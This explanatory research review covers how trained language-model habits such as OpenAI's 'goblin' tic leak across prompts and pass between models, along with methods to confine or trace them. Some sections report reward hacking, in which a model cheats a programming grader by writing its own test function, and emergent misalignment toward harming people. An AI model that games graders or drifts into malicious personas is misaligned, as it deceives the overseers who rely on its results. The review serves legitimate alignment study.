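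In the models with narrow goblin habits, patching at the system prompt sharply reduced the goblins, while patching at the header had little effect. The model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" showed the opposite pattern. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to cheat under the same prompt, patching the header at one middle layer lowered the cheating rate from 72% to 46%.

The result fits the theory, but any other result would have been surprising. A habit that appears under only one prompt must depend on that prompt somewhere in the network, while a habit that appears under every prompt need not. Patching locates this dependence but doesn't establish that a persona is stored there.

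### Earlier training makes later habits spread

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that changed the model's earlier training. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on one habit with no system prompt, then trained it again under a distinctive prompt. When both stages taught the goblin habit, average narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8.

Part of that fall is unsurprising, because the first stage alone put goblins in 46.4% of answers under other prompts and nothing in the second stage would have removed them. The more important result is that the second stage raised that rate to 68.0%. In a fresh model, the same training put goblins in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt but only 0.4% elsewhere.

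The evidence from cheating is weaker. Its narrowness fell from 51.0 points to 5.8, but the second stage raised the rate under other prompts only from 64.5% to 71.0%, so most of the change was left over from the first stage. In the cleanest comparison, which involves two unrelated habits, narrowness for agreeing with wrong arithmetic fell from 20.7 points to 7.4 after a first stage that taught only goblins.

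The researchers also deliberately moved the nerdy persona closer to the default. They trained the model under the nerdy prompt to continue web text as it would have with no system prompt, which cut the prompt's distance from the default from 0.0221 to 0.0014. They then taught the habits as before. Narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero for cheating and from 26.0 to 5.6 for agreeing with wrong arithmetic, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins.

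In a control run, the first stage trained one unrelated persona to answer like another, which left the nerdy prompt's distance from the default almost unchanged. Narrowness still fell by 9 points for wrong arithmetic and rose by more than 7 for cheating, so changes of that size may have nothing to do with distance. The goblin habit is also hard to explain by distance, because it stayed mostly confined to its prompt even after that prompt had moved 94% of the way to the default.

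### The nerdy prompt that barely leaked

Before any such intervention, the goblin habit was tied to the nerdy opening words, with a narrowness of 61.9 points. The theory predicts this for a distant persona, but it looks like the opposite of what happened at OpenAI, where goblin mentions rose during training both with and without the Nerdy prompt.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different measures. OpenAI compared relative growth, while narrowness is a difference in percentage points. In the earlier example, both rates quadrupled, to 4% and 0.08%, so the leak was complete by OpenAI's measure. But narrowness is 3.92 points out of a possible 4, so the habit looks almost perfectly confined.

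The same could be true of the 0.4% rate that Zhao and colleagues found on prompts not used in training. If the original model mentioned goblins in 0.01% of its answers to such prompts, the rate rose 40-fold. Users of a popular chatbot would notice even a 0.4% rate over long conversations.

Training history may also reconcile them. OpenAI's models go through many rounds of training, and the company found goblins in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5. If those examples came without the Nerdy prompt, they would have acted like the first stage of the two-stage experiment, and the effect of any later reward for goblins would have spread more easily. This could help explain GPT-5.5's goblins, but it helps less with the first rise, unless earlier models had already picked up the habit from similar data.

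### How far Nerdy was from the default persona

The theory could also still be right if ChatGPT's Nerdy persona was close to its default persona. The prompt described an AI mentor, which is a kind of assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped where such characters lie inside three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions under five prompts per role. They then averaged the activations over each role's answers to get a vector for that role.

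The roles varied mainly along a line from bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other. The default persona was almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues define the assistant axis as the average activation of the default persona minus the average over all the roles. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations steers the model along the axis and changes how firmly it keeps to its usual identity. When Qwen 3 32B was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, but it claimed to have been born in São Paulo when steered away from the assistant end.

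A playful mentor is hard to place on this map because teachers were among the roles closest to the default persona in Llama 3.3 70B, while "flippant", "irreverent" and "goofy" were among the most distant traits in Qwen. Zhao and colleagues measured only the first sentence of the Nerdy prompt, in much smaller models, and only OpenAI could measure the full prompt in GPT-5.4.

The axis might also explain how goblins could appear without the Nerdy prompt even if the habit had stayed with its persona. In simulated conversations, Lu and colleagues found that models stayed near the default during coding and most writing tasks but drifted away when users talked about their emotions, pressed the model about its own nature, or asked for a particular author's voice. The latest user message predicted the model's position on the axis well. A user who jokes with ChatGPT might therefore bring out something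 close to the Nerdy persona, including its mentions of goblins, under any system prompt. Sorting OpenAI's samples by the tone of the user's message would test this.

Lu and colleagues also developed a way to limit drift, called activation capping. If $h$ is the activation at some layer, $v$ the axis and $\tau$ a threshold, they replace $h$ with

$$h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

This leaves $h$ unchanged if its component along the axis is above the threshold, and otherwise raises that component to the threshold. Capping several layers at once cut harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60% with little or no loss on standard tests. It might also remove goblins that depend on drift, but not those that had become part of the default persona, because it pushes the model towards that persona.

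Related work looks at single traits instead of whole characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how Chen and colleagues found persona vectors, their name for directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy and evil. (Zhao and colleagues use the same term for the average state that a prompt produces.) System prompts, examples in the conversation and training data can all move a model along these directions. Adding a persona vector to the activations changes the character of the text, often without making it less fluent. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), a model steered towards evil continued a sentence about a person who finds a flaw in a system by adding a plan to wreak havoc on the world.

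If playfulness has such a direction, rewarding the model under one prompt could shift it in that direction under every prompt, and goblins would spread with other kinds of whimsy. That would fit the chart of ChatGPT's personalities, in which goblin mentions rose most under Nerdy, Quirky and Friendly. Nobody has published a persona vector for goblins or playfulness in the GPT-5 models.

### When a reward teaches the habit

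In the goblin experiments, the models copied finished answers that all contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's models wrote their own answers, which a reward then scored. Zhao and colleagues' models are also tiny compared with ChatGPT's. So their work shows that a prompt can control how far a habit spreads, but it does not recreate what a persona reward did.

A formula for RL helps to fill this gap. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use a known result for how the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ changes when training follows the exact gradient of the average reward over $N$ prompts:

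$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'}\mathrm{Cov}_{y'}\bigl[r(x',y'),\,K\bigl((x,y),(x',y')\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $y'$ is an answer that the model might give to another prompt $x'$, and $r$ is its reward. The kernel $K$ is large when the parameter changes that make $y'$ more likely under $x'$ also make $y$ more likely under $x$. If every prompt had its own parameters, $K$ would be zero between different prompts, and a habit learned on one prompt could not leak to another.

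In the goblin case, let $y$ be an answer that mentions a goblin and $x$ a question asked without the Nerdy prompt. Training on a Nerdy prompt $x'$ makes $y$ more likely if goblin answers to $x'$ tend to score well and the parameter changes that favor them overlap with those that favor $y$ given $x$. The distance between two prompts' personas may be a rough proxy for this overlap, with more distant prompts sharing less, but neither paper tests this.

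Li and colleagues studied what happens when different prompts reward different wrong answers. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. They varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before RL, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. After RL, the share was 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer and 16% when all 64 shared one.

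The second figure is unreliable, since the median of its ten runs was 11%, below the starting level. At a higher learning rate, however, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the result no longer depended on how many problems shared the error, so shared parameters caused that dependence. The direction of the change was less reliable, since at the highest learning rates even wrong answers that only one problem accepted became more common.

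This happens because training on a problem that accepts a given wrong answer makes that answer more likely on every problem, while training on one that rejects it has the opposite effect. The Nerdy reward favoured creature words in about three quarters of OpenAI's datasets, so it resembled an error that many prompts accept. The rewards for other personalities may not have counteracted it. If a reward doesn't depend on whether an answer mentions goblins, goblin answers score the same as others on average, so training on its prompts does little to offset the effect of the Nerdy prompts.

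The online essay *RL creates split personas* reaches a nearly opposite conclusion from similar premises. It argues that rewarding bad behaviour in one setting produces both a general change (cheating is acceptable) and a conditional one (cheating is acceptable in tasks like this). Training in other settings cancels much of the general change but not the conditional one. After enough RL, a model would then adopt whichever persona earns the most reward in each context. The essay is about models that cheat in difficult programming environments and behave well elsewhere. It reports no new experiments and describes its view as "far from being proven".

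For goblins, the disagreement depends on whether other training discourages the habit. Honesty training discourages cheating, but few rewards penalize mentioning goblins. ChatGPT's Efficient and Professional personalities were probably trained with a reward that did discourage whimsy. Goblin mentions fell under those two personalities and rose under the default one, so the habit seems to have split as the essay would predict.

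### Asking for the trait in order to confine it

Marks and colleagues explain the effect of a training example differently. In their persona selection model, a language model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They predict an example's effect by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request, because training on the example makes the Assistant more like that character.

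Marks and colleagues use this to explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave broadly. For example, models trained to write insecure code when users hadn't asked for it have expressed a desire to harm people. Someone who slips flaws into code is probably malicious in other ways, so the training makes the Assistant more malicious in general. If the user asks for insecure code, writing it suggests only that the Assistant follows instructions. They compare the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

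The results from Zhao and colleagues count against the idea that the goblins leaked because the Nerdy prompt had no instruction to mention them. That prompt called for playful language but didn't mention creatures. On this account, the model was playful because it was following the prompt, but it mentioned goblins because the Assistant had a preference for them, which would remain without the prompt. The nerdy prompt that Zhao and colleagues used didn't call for goblins either, yet the goblins stayed confined to that prompt.

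Developers can apply the idea through inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the trait they do not want. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction in the training prompts, the model picked up both traits. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and removed it for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

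Tan and colleagues suggest that the added line makes the trait less surprising. The model already produces Spanish when told to, so it has little left to learn about Spanish, and training changes its general behavior less. In support, they found that a prompt works only if it describes the trait. A prompt that mentioned the flaws worked against emergent misalignment from insecure code, while a similar one that mentioned only writing code did not. They also taught a small model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit mention of the language.

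Inoculating against the goblin habit would mean leaving "You should always include Goblin in your answer" in the prompts during fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues included that line in the instructions they used to generate their data, then removed it before training. They did not report a goblin run that kept it, so nobody knows how inoculation would compare with a distant persona for this habit.

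### Protecting the default persona

The remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose is persona-preserving regularization. An ordinary KL penalty holds the model close to a reference under the prompts used in training, so it resists the new habit even where the developer wants it. The new method applies the penalty under the default prompt instead:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(f_0(\cdot\mid s_0,x)\,\|\,f(\cdot\mid s_0,x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

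The first term is the usual fine-tuning loss under the training prompt. The second compares the model in training, $f$, with a frozen copy of the original, $f_0$, when neither has a system prompt. This penalizes the model for changing its default answers, but not for talking about goblins under its training prompt. A simpler version, called replay, mixes some of the original model's default answers into the training data.

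Zhao and colleagues tested both versions on the hard case, a goblin habit taught under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The first two columns of figures give the share of answers with a goblin, and narrowness is the difference between them in percentage points.

| Model | Method | Training prompt | Other prompts | Narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 56.0% | 39.4% | 16.6 |
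| Qwen3-4B | KL penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Replay | 62.7% | 4.0% | 58.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 60.1% | 50.5% | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KL penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Replay | 64.7% | 5.4% | 59.3 |

In Qwen3-4B, the penalty removed almost nine tenths of the goblins under other prompts, while the model kept its goblin habit under the training prompt. The penalty applied only when there was no system prompt, yet goblins also became rare under prompts for a merchant or a noir detective. This is good evidence that those personas draw on the default one. But adding the penalty also means that training contrasts answers with goblins under the training prompt with answers without them when there is no system prompt, so the model may simply learn to treat the training prompt as the cue for goblins.

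If OpenAI had used such a penalty, it might have kept the goblins in Nerdy, where some users enjoyed them. But the method preserves whatever the original model does, including any habit of mentioning goblins that the default persona already had when training began.

### Cheating under reinforcement learning

Zhao and colleagues ran one RL experiment, on cheating rather than goblins. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems, using an expert-programmer prompt and a faulty grader. The model could write its own version of the grader's test function, and if that function ran without an error, the answer earned the same reward as a correct solution. The table gives the lowest and highest average results across four test prompts, including one with an instruction not to cheat.

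| Method | Cheating | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0% | 37.3–43.3% |
| RL with no penalty | 41.8–54.7% | 43.3–45.4% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 0% | 38.9–42.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 23.3–45.1% | 37.8–40.0% |
| Persona-preserving regularization | 0–0.2% | 42.7–45.1% |

The new method removed nearly all the cheating and kept most of the gain in correct solutions. Repeated runs of RL without a penalty varied by several points, so the small differences in correct solutions between the two methods mean little, but the difference in cheating is far too large to be chance.

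Unlike in the goblin experiment, the behaviour also disappeared under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues say this is probably because RL can reinforce only what the model tries. The original model never cheated in their tests, and the penalty discouraged it from discovering how. But if a model already mentions goblins occasionally, RL can reinforce those mentions. The result therefore does not show that the method would stop a persona reward from producing a verbal tic.

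Inoculation prompting did badly here. Its training prompt explained the loophole and stated that using it would earn full marks. With no system prompt at test time, the cheating rate averaged 23.3% and varied widely between runs (standard deviation 17.4 points). Under the other three prompts, it was between 39% and 45%. The explanation may have been the problem, since the model didn't have to find the loophole itself.

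This result comes from one wording, one loophole and one small model, and wording matters a good deal. Tan and colleagues found that prompts mentioning malice prevented emergent misalignment more fully than prompts that mentioned only evil. They tested only supervised fine-tuning and left RL as an open question. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has used inoculation in the RL of production models.

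### A confined habit can come back

A habit confined to certain contexts remains in the model. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. The rate was 25% when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the training data.

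They found the same problem with inoculation prompting. The inoculation prompt brought the bad behaviour back, and so did harmless prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a related method and found that negating the training prompt also often failed to prevent the behaviour.

Prompts that resemble the training prompt in structure seem to cause more leakage than prompts that resemble it in subject matter. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested a variant of inoculation with six kinds of prompt that did not ask for the unwanted trait. In all three of its experiments on harmful advice, the trait leaked most under prompts structured like the training prompt.

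These experiments mostly concern harmful behaviour, but they suggest that it may be hard to check whether a verbal tic has gone. A model could pass a test with no system prompt and still mention goblins when a company's prompt resembled the old Nerdy one. If a developer had inoculated the model with a line about always mentioning goblins, even an instruction never to mention them might trigger the habit.

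## Habits passed on through text written by models

A habit can persist after its reward is removed if the next model is trained on answers written while the reward was in use. This may have happened with the creature words that OpenAI found in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. A habit can also spread to another developer's model, because developers often train on answers from models they did not build. For example, the Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Olmo 3 on answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

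Deleting every example in the data that contains the word may not remove the habit, because a model's text carries other traces of the model that wrote it. Deletion should work if the habit is passed on only by the word itself.

### How recognizable a model's text is

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin et al., 2025) measured how strong these traces are by training a classifier on answers to the same prompts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, with 10,000 answers from each. On new answers, the classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

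Much of the signal comes from word choice. A simple classifier that used only single words and word pairs reached 85.5% accuracy, helped by favourites such as ChatGPT's "certainly" and Claude's "according to". The full classifier was still right 88.9% of the time when the words in each answer were shuffled.

The researchers then had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers and trained new classifiers on the results. The classifiers were 91.4% accurate on paraphrases, 91.8% on Chinese translations and 58.1% on one-paragraph summaries. The Chinese translations contained no English pet words, so the classifier must have relied on something else, perhaps which points an answer makes and in how much detail. But the experiment did not track any particular word, and paraphrasing may well remove a tic while leaving other signs of the author.

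Models trained on another model's text inherit its habits. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. They also trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on answers to the same prompts, one copy on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's. A classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time. The copies were identical before training, so the difference must have come from the answers.

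Such a classifier cannot establish whose text a model learned from. One classifier trained without Grok-2's answers attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT, but its only options were the models in its training data. Two models can also sound alike because their developers bought similar data or rewarded similar answers. The same doubt applies when users claim that one model's jargon came from another.

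### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

A model can even pass on a preference through text that has nothing to do with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
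2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A "student", which is the same model without the cat prompt, is fine-tuned on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, using 50 different questions and 100 answers to each.

In runs with Qwen2.5-7B, Nief and colleagues found that training a student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves raised the share of the student's answers naming a wolf from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% under Qwen's default system prompt. With a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT, the share reached 97.9%. But the effect is unreliable. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at all, and Llama 3.1 showed no subliminal learning.

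The numbers can carry the preference because a system prompt slightly changes the probability of everything the model writes. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, make this precise. Suppose the teacher wrote its answers under prompt $s^*$, and someone tries to predict them using the same model under another prompt $s$. The average prediction loss is

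$$\mathcal{L}(s)=H+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid s)\bigr)$$

where $H$ does not depend on $s$. The second term is zero when $s$ is the teacher's prompt and, under mild conditions, positive for every other prompt. With enough unfiltered data, the numbers therefore identify the prompt.

Developers can use a method from Hu and colleagues to inspect data before training on it. The researchers fitted an artificial prompt, made of vectors instead of words, to each set of numbers a model had written. They then asked the model to put that prompt into words and kept the sentences that best predicted the data. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered text named the right animal. Using the same model that had written the numbers gave them an advantage.

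### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues saw the effect mainly when teacher and student came from the same starting model. They explained this with an argument about gradient descent, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarize. A simplified version starts with a student whose parameters are $\theta_0$ and a teacher that training has moved slightly, to $\theta_0+\varepsilon\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into a change in the model's output on some input. The two models' outputs then differ by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, its parameters change by

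$$\delta=\eta\varepsilon J^{\top}J\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\varepsilon\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never goes against the teacher's change, and usually goes partly in the same direction. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers. If $\Delta$ was a gradient step towards expressing a liking for cats, the student's step also makes it slightly more likely to express one.

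The argument fails for a student with a different starting point. The student's outputs differ from the teacher's in many ways unrelated to cats, and its $J$ also differs, so the product can be positive or negative. Even with a shared starting point, the result applies only to small steps and to a teacher changed by training, so it does not cover the number experiments above, where the teacher had only a different prompt.

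Tang and colleagues tested the condition on versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model that its developers had pretrained several times on the same text. They counted the runs in which the student preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did, and measured the gain in probability in those runs.

| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
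|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial parameters, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Sharing initial parameters clearly helps, but it isn't necessary. By chance alone, usually no more than about 2% of the runs in the last row would rank above every control. In a second family of models, sharing the pretraining text helped at least as much as sharing the initial parameters. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models also needed training long enough to damage the student's general language ability, and a commercial developer would avoid that.

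The same experiments bear on a dispute about the training method's role. Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training only a small addition to the model's weights, because the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the weights, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

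The preference also depended on the system prompt. The Qwen student chose wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the same system prompt used in training, but 12.9% of the time when tested without one. A subliminal preference can thus be as narrow as the goblin habits that Zhao and colleagues trained under unusual personas.

### Does deleting the word delete the tic?

The number experiments show that a preference can survive the removal of every explicit mention of it, but they only suggest that a verbal tic would too. The student was asked to name its favourite animal, whereas a tic such as mentioning goblins in tax advice appears unprompted. The teacher was also told to be obsessed with its animal, while a tic may be no more than a raised probability for one word. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues described the traits they studied as simplistic and called for research on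 more complex ones.

Whether a filter can stop a student from learning a visible word depends on how the student is trained. In ordinary fine-tuning, the student trains only on the text that the teacher wrote, so it cannot copy a word that the filter has removed. But some developers train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A teacher that overuses the word "goblin" can then give it a high probability where the text says "problem", and the student learns from that probability even though "goblin" never appears in the filtered text.

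Tang and colleagues tested this with a teacher model that favoured bears. Among the ten tokens with the highest probability at each point, words related to bears appeared more than a hundred times as often as in the untrained model. Removing 43 spellings of animal names from the training loss sharply reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it. A word filter for this kind of training would have to act on the probabilities as well as the text.

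The closest test on a real phrase comes from Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned a partly trained Olmo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and looked for the reassurance "your feelings are valid". Only about 50 of the examples (0.2%) paired "valid" with a word such as "feelings". They used several methods to rank all the examples by their likely influence on the habit, then removed the top 2,500 and retrained. The retrained model used the phrase as often as before.

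This result is less conclusive than it sounds, because the rankings did more than search for the phrase. One used an AI judge told to look for indirect influence, so some of the 50 examples may have stayed in. The model may also have been trained on the phrase before fine-tuning, in a stage that already included assistant-style answers. When Rosser and Lee started from a checkpoint saved before that stage, removing the top 10% worked somewhat better.

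Their filters did work when the cause was concentrated in one recognizable set of examples. In a mixture of 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, the AI judge picked out 97.3% of the risky advice. Removing the 6,000 examples it ranked highest cut the share of misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero, while removing 6,000 at random cut it only to 13.9%.

Deleting an example also deletes its prompt, which can defeat the purpose of filtering. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes a case in which Gemini models sometimes deny that the year is 2026. The researchers fine-tuned a base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training data. The model picked up the habit when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when it was trained on Olmo's original answers.

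For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Using Olmo's answers for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the confusion. Deleting the 734 prompts instead had almost no effect on it, even though both changes removed the Gemini answers that mentioned dates.

Google DeepMind does not know exactly why. One possibility is that after a deletion the student has no example of how to handle dates, so it falls back on whatever the other Gemini answers imply about its character. A replacement answer provides that example. The same could happen with goblins, because a filter removes the playful requests most likely to produce a goblin and adds no goblin-free answers in their place. Rewriting those answers, or taking them from a model without the habit, might therefore work better than deleting them, but the experiment concerned a mistaken belief rather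 than a favourite word.

OpenAI's filter for creature words may still have helped, because the company also removed the reward for using them, and a model that has not learned the habit elsewhere is less likely to show it.

### Tracing a habit to its examples

A developer who can't rely on a list of words needs another way to find the training examples that caused a habit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this problem training data attribution. Some methods search the data for text that matches the model's output, while others estimate how much each example changed the model. The second kind can find influential examples that don't contain the word the model overuses.

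Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports a method that uses the model's internal activations. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied OLMo 2 7B, which had become more willing to answer harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction. The change happened during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Let $a(y)$ be the average activation when the model from before DPO reads answer $y$. The method computes

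$$b=\overline{a(y_{\text{after}})-a(y_{\text{before}})},\qquad d_i=a(y_i^{\text{accepted}})-a(y_i^{\text{rejected}})$$

The vector $b$ represents the average change in behaviour over 150 harmful requests, and $d_i$ represents what training pair $i$ encourages. The pairs whose $d_i$ is closest in direction to $b$ are the most likely to have caused the change.

The researchers then edited the data and repeated the DPO stage, a kind of test that the goblin case lacks. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs reduced it by 78%, but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. Twenty language models had written the answers, and dropping the four worst sources reduced the behaviour by 84%. So knowing which model wrote an example may sometimes be enough to decide whether to remove it. The same method could start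 from pairs of answers with and without a goblin, though Goodfire did not test it on a verbal tic.

Tracing a word to individual rollouts in reinforcement learning is harder. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, rewarded a small Qwen model for using the nonsense word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained "frobnitz". Standard attribution methods picked out the rewarded rollouts more than four times as often as chance. But ranking training steps by the size of their updates, without reference to the word, did about as well, so the methods had mostly found the steps in which the model was learning anything.

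In three earlier runs with a similar set-up, Nautiyal removed the rewarded rollouts and retrained, which lowered the word's incidence by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Removing the same number of other rollouts changed nothing. In the first run, the model still used the word in about 65% of test answers, because ten fine-tuning examples had taught it the association before the reward was introduced.

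## "Delve" and other words that chatbots overuse

Nautiyal could trace a nonsense word because it had been planted for the experiment. Nobody outside OpenAI can trace "delve", the most famous word that chatbots overuse, in the same way. Early in 2024, people on social media noticed that it had become far more common in scientific abstracts and suspected ChatGPT. OpenAI has not released the example answers and ratings behind that model, so researchers have had to work backwards from published papers and open models.

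### Counting excess words

The method comes from epidemiology. Statisticians estimate a pandemic's toll by taking the number of deaths and subtracting the number that earlier years would predict. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied the idea to words. They took 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For each word and year they found its incidence, $p$. The expected incidence for 2024, $q$, continues the trend from 2021 to 2022:

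$$q_{2024}=p_{2022}+2\max(p_{2022}-p_{2021},\,0)$$

The formula leaves out 2023 because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and could already have affected abstracts from 2023. If a word was becoming rarer, the formula uses its 2022 frequency as the expected level, which makes any later excess look smaller.

The difference between a word's observed and expected frequency, $p-q$, is useful for detecting overuse of common words, and the ratio $p/q$ is useful for rare ones. In 2024, the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected, and "underscores" was 13.8 times as common.

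The COVID-19 pandemic also changed vocabulary, producing up to 190 excess words in a year, but nearly all of them were terms specific to the subject, such as "remdesivir". Of the 454 excess words in 2024, 379 were style words that would fit any subject, and two thirds of those were verbs.

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) extended the count to the end of 2025 and compared it with a trend fitted to 2018–2022. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", while the trend predicted 33%. Models can only have added the word to abstracts they were used on, so authors must have used them for at least 17% of abstracts.

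A tighter bound allows for abstracts that would have contained the word anyway. If models helped with a share $m$ of abstracts, and the word's incidence in those is $p_{\text{model}}$, then

$$p=(1-m)\,q+m\,p_{\text{model}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\frac{p-q}{p_{\text{model}}-q}\ \ge\ \frac{p-q}{1-q}$$

because $p_{\text{model}}$ cannot exceed 1. For "these", the bound is 0.17/0.67, or about 25%.

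Counting a single word misses every model-processed abstract that doesn't contain it, so both teams combined many words. Kobak and colleagues found a gap of 13.6 points with 291 rare style words and 13.4 points with a separate set of ten common ones, and concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. Holzwarth and colleagues used the tighter formula and a better choice of words on a related collection of open-access papers. Their estimates were much higher, at 31% for 2024 and 68% for December 2025.

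These figures measure how many authors used a model, not how often a model uses a word. Authors also edit the model's output. Kobak and colleagues found a lower bound for model use of about 5% in British papers and 20% in Chinese and South Korean ones, but they point out that native speakers may simply be better at deleting the words that models overuse.

### From papers to the chatbot

A word can become more common for reasons unrelated to chatbots. "Omicron" did so because of the COVID-19 variant. "Mash" became ten times as common for no obvious reason, but ChatGPT doesn't overuse it. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, therefore used two tests. They went through the words whose use had grown most in PubMed abstracts between 2020 and 2024 until they had 50 with no clear explanation for the growth. They then had GPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and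 write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were significantly more common in the chatbot's abstracts than in the originals. These 21 "focal words" include four forms of "delve", as well as "intricate", "showcasing" and "garnered".

The human-written abstracts are a fair baseline for a tic because they covered the same research as the other set and came from before ChatGPT. Counting occurrences per million words corrected for length.

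One study found that "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words in published abstracts. This 68-fold increase is larger than the 28-fold excess that Kobak and colleagues found, partly because the study counted occurrences instead of abstracts. The choice of baseline probably also contributes. Nearly all of the study's 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and a comparison with 2020 ignores that trend.

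### Before and after preference training

The ideal way to find the cause is to compare the same model with and without each stage of training. OpenAI offered no such pair, so Juzek and Ward used Meta's Llama 2, which comes in a Base version and a Chat version with fine-tuning and training on human preferences. They measured how well each version predicted the human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them, with lower scores being better. Base did slightly better on the human abstracts (1.616 against 1.633), while Chat did clearly better on the rewrites (0.886 against 1.051).

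The two versions share an architecture, so the later training must have brought Llama closer to ChatGPT's style. But the test doesn't examine the 21 words separately.

In their next study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 to Llama 3.2-3B Base and its further-trained counterpart, Instruct, and had each model continue them. Each model wrote more than two million words. The verb "underscore" occurred 29 times as often in Instruct's text (124.9 times per million words) as in Base's (4.3 times per million).

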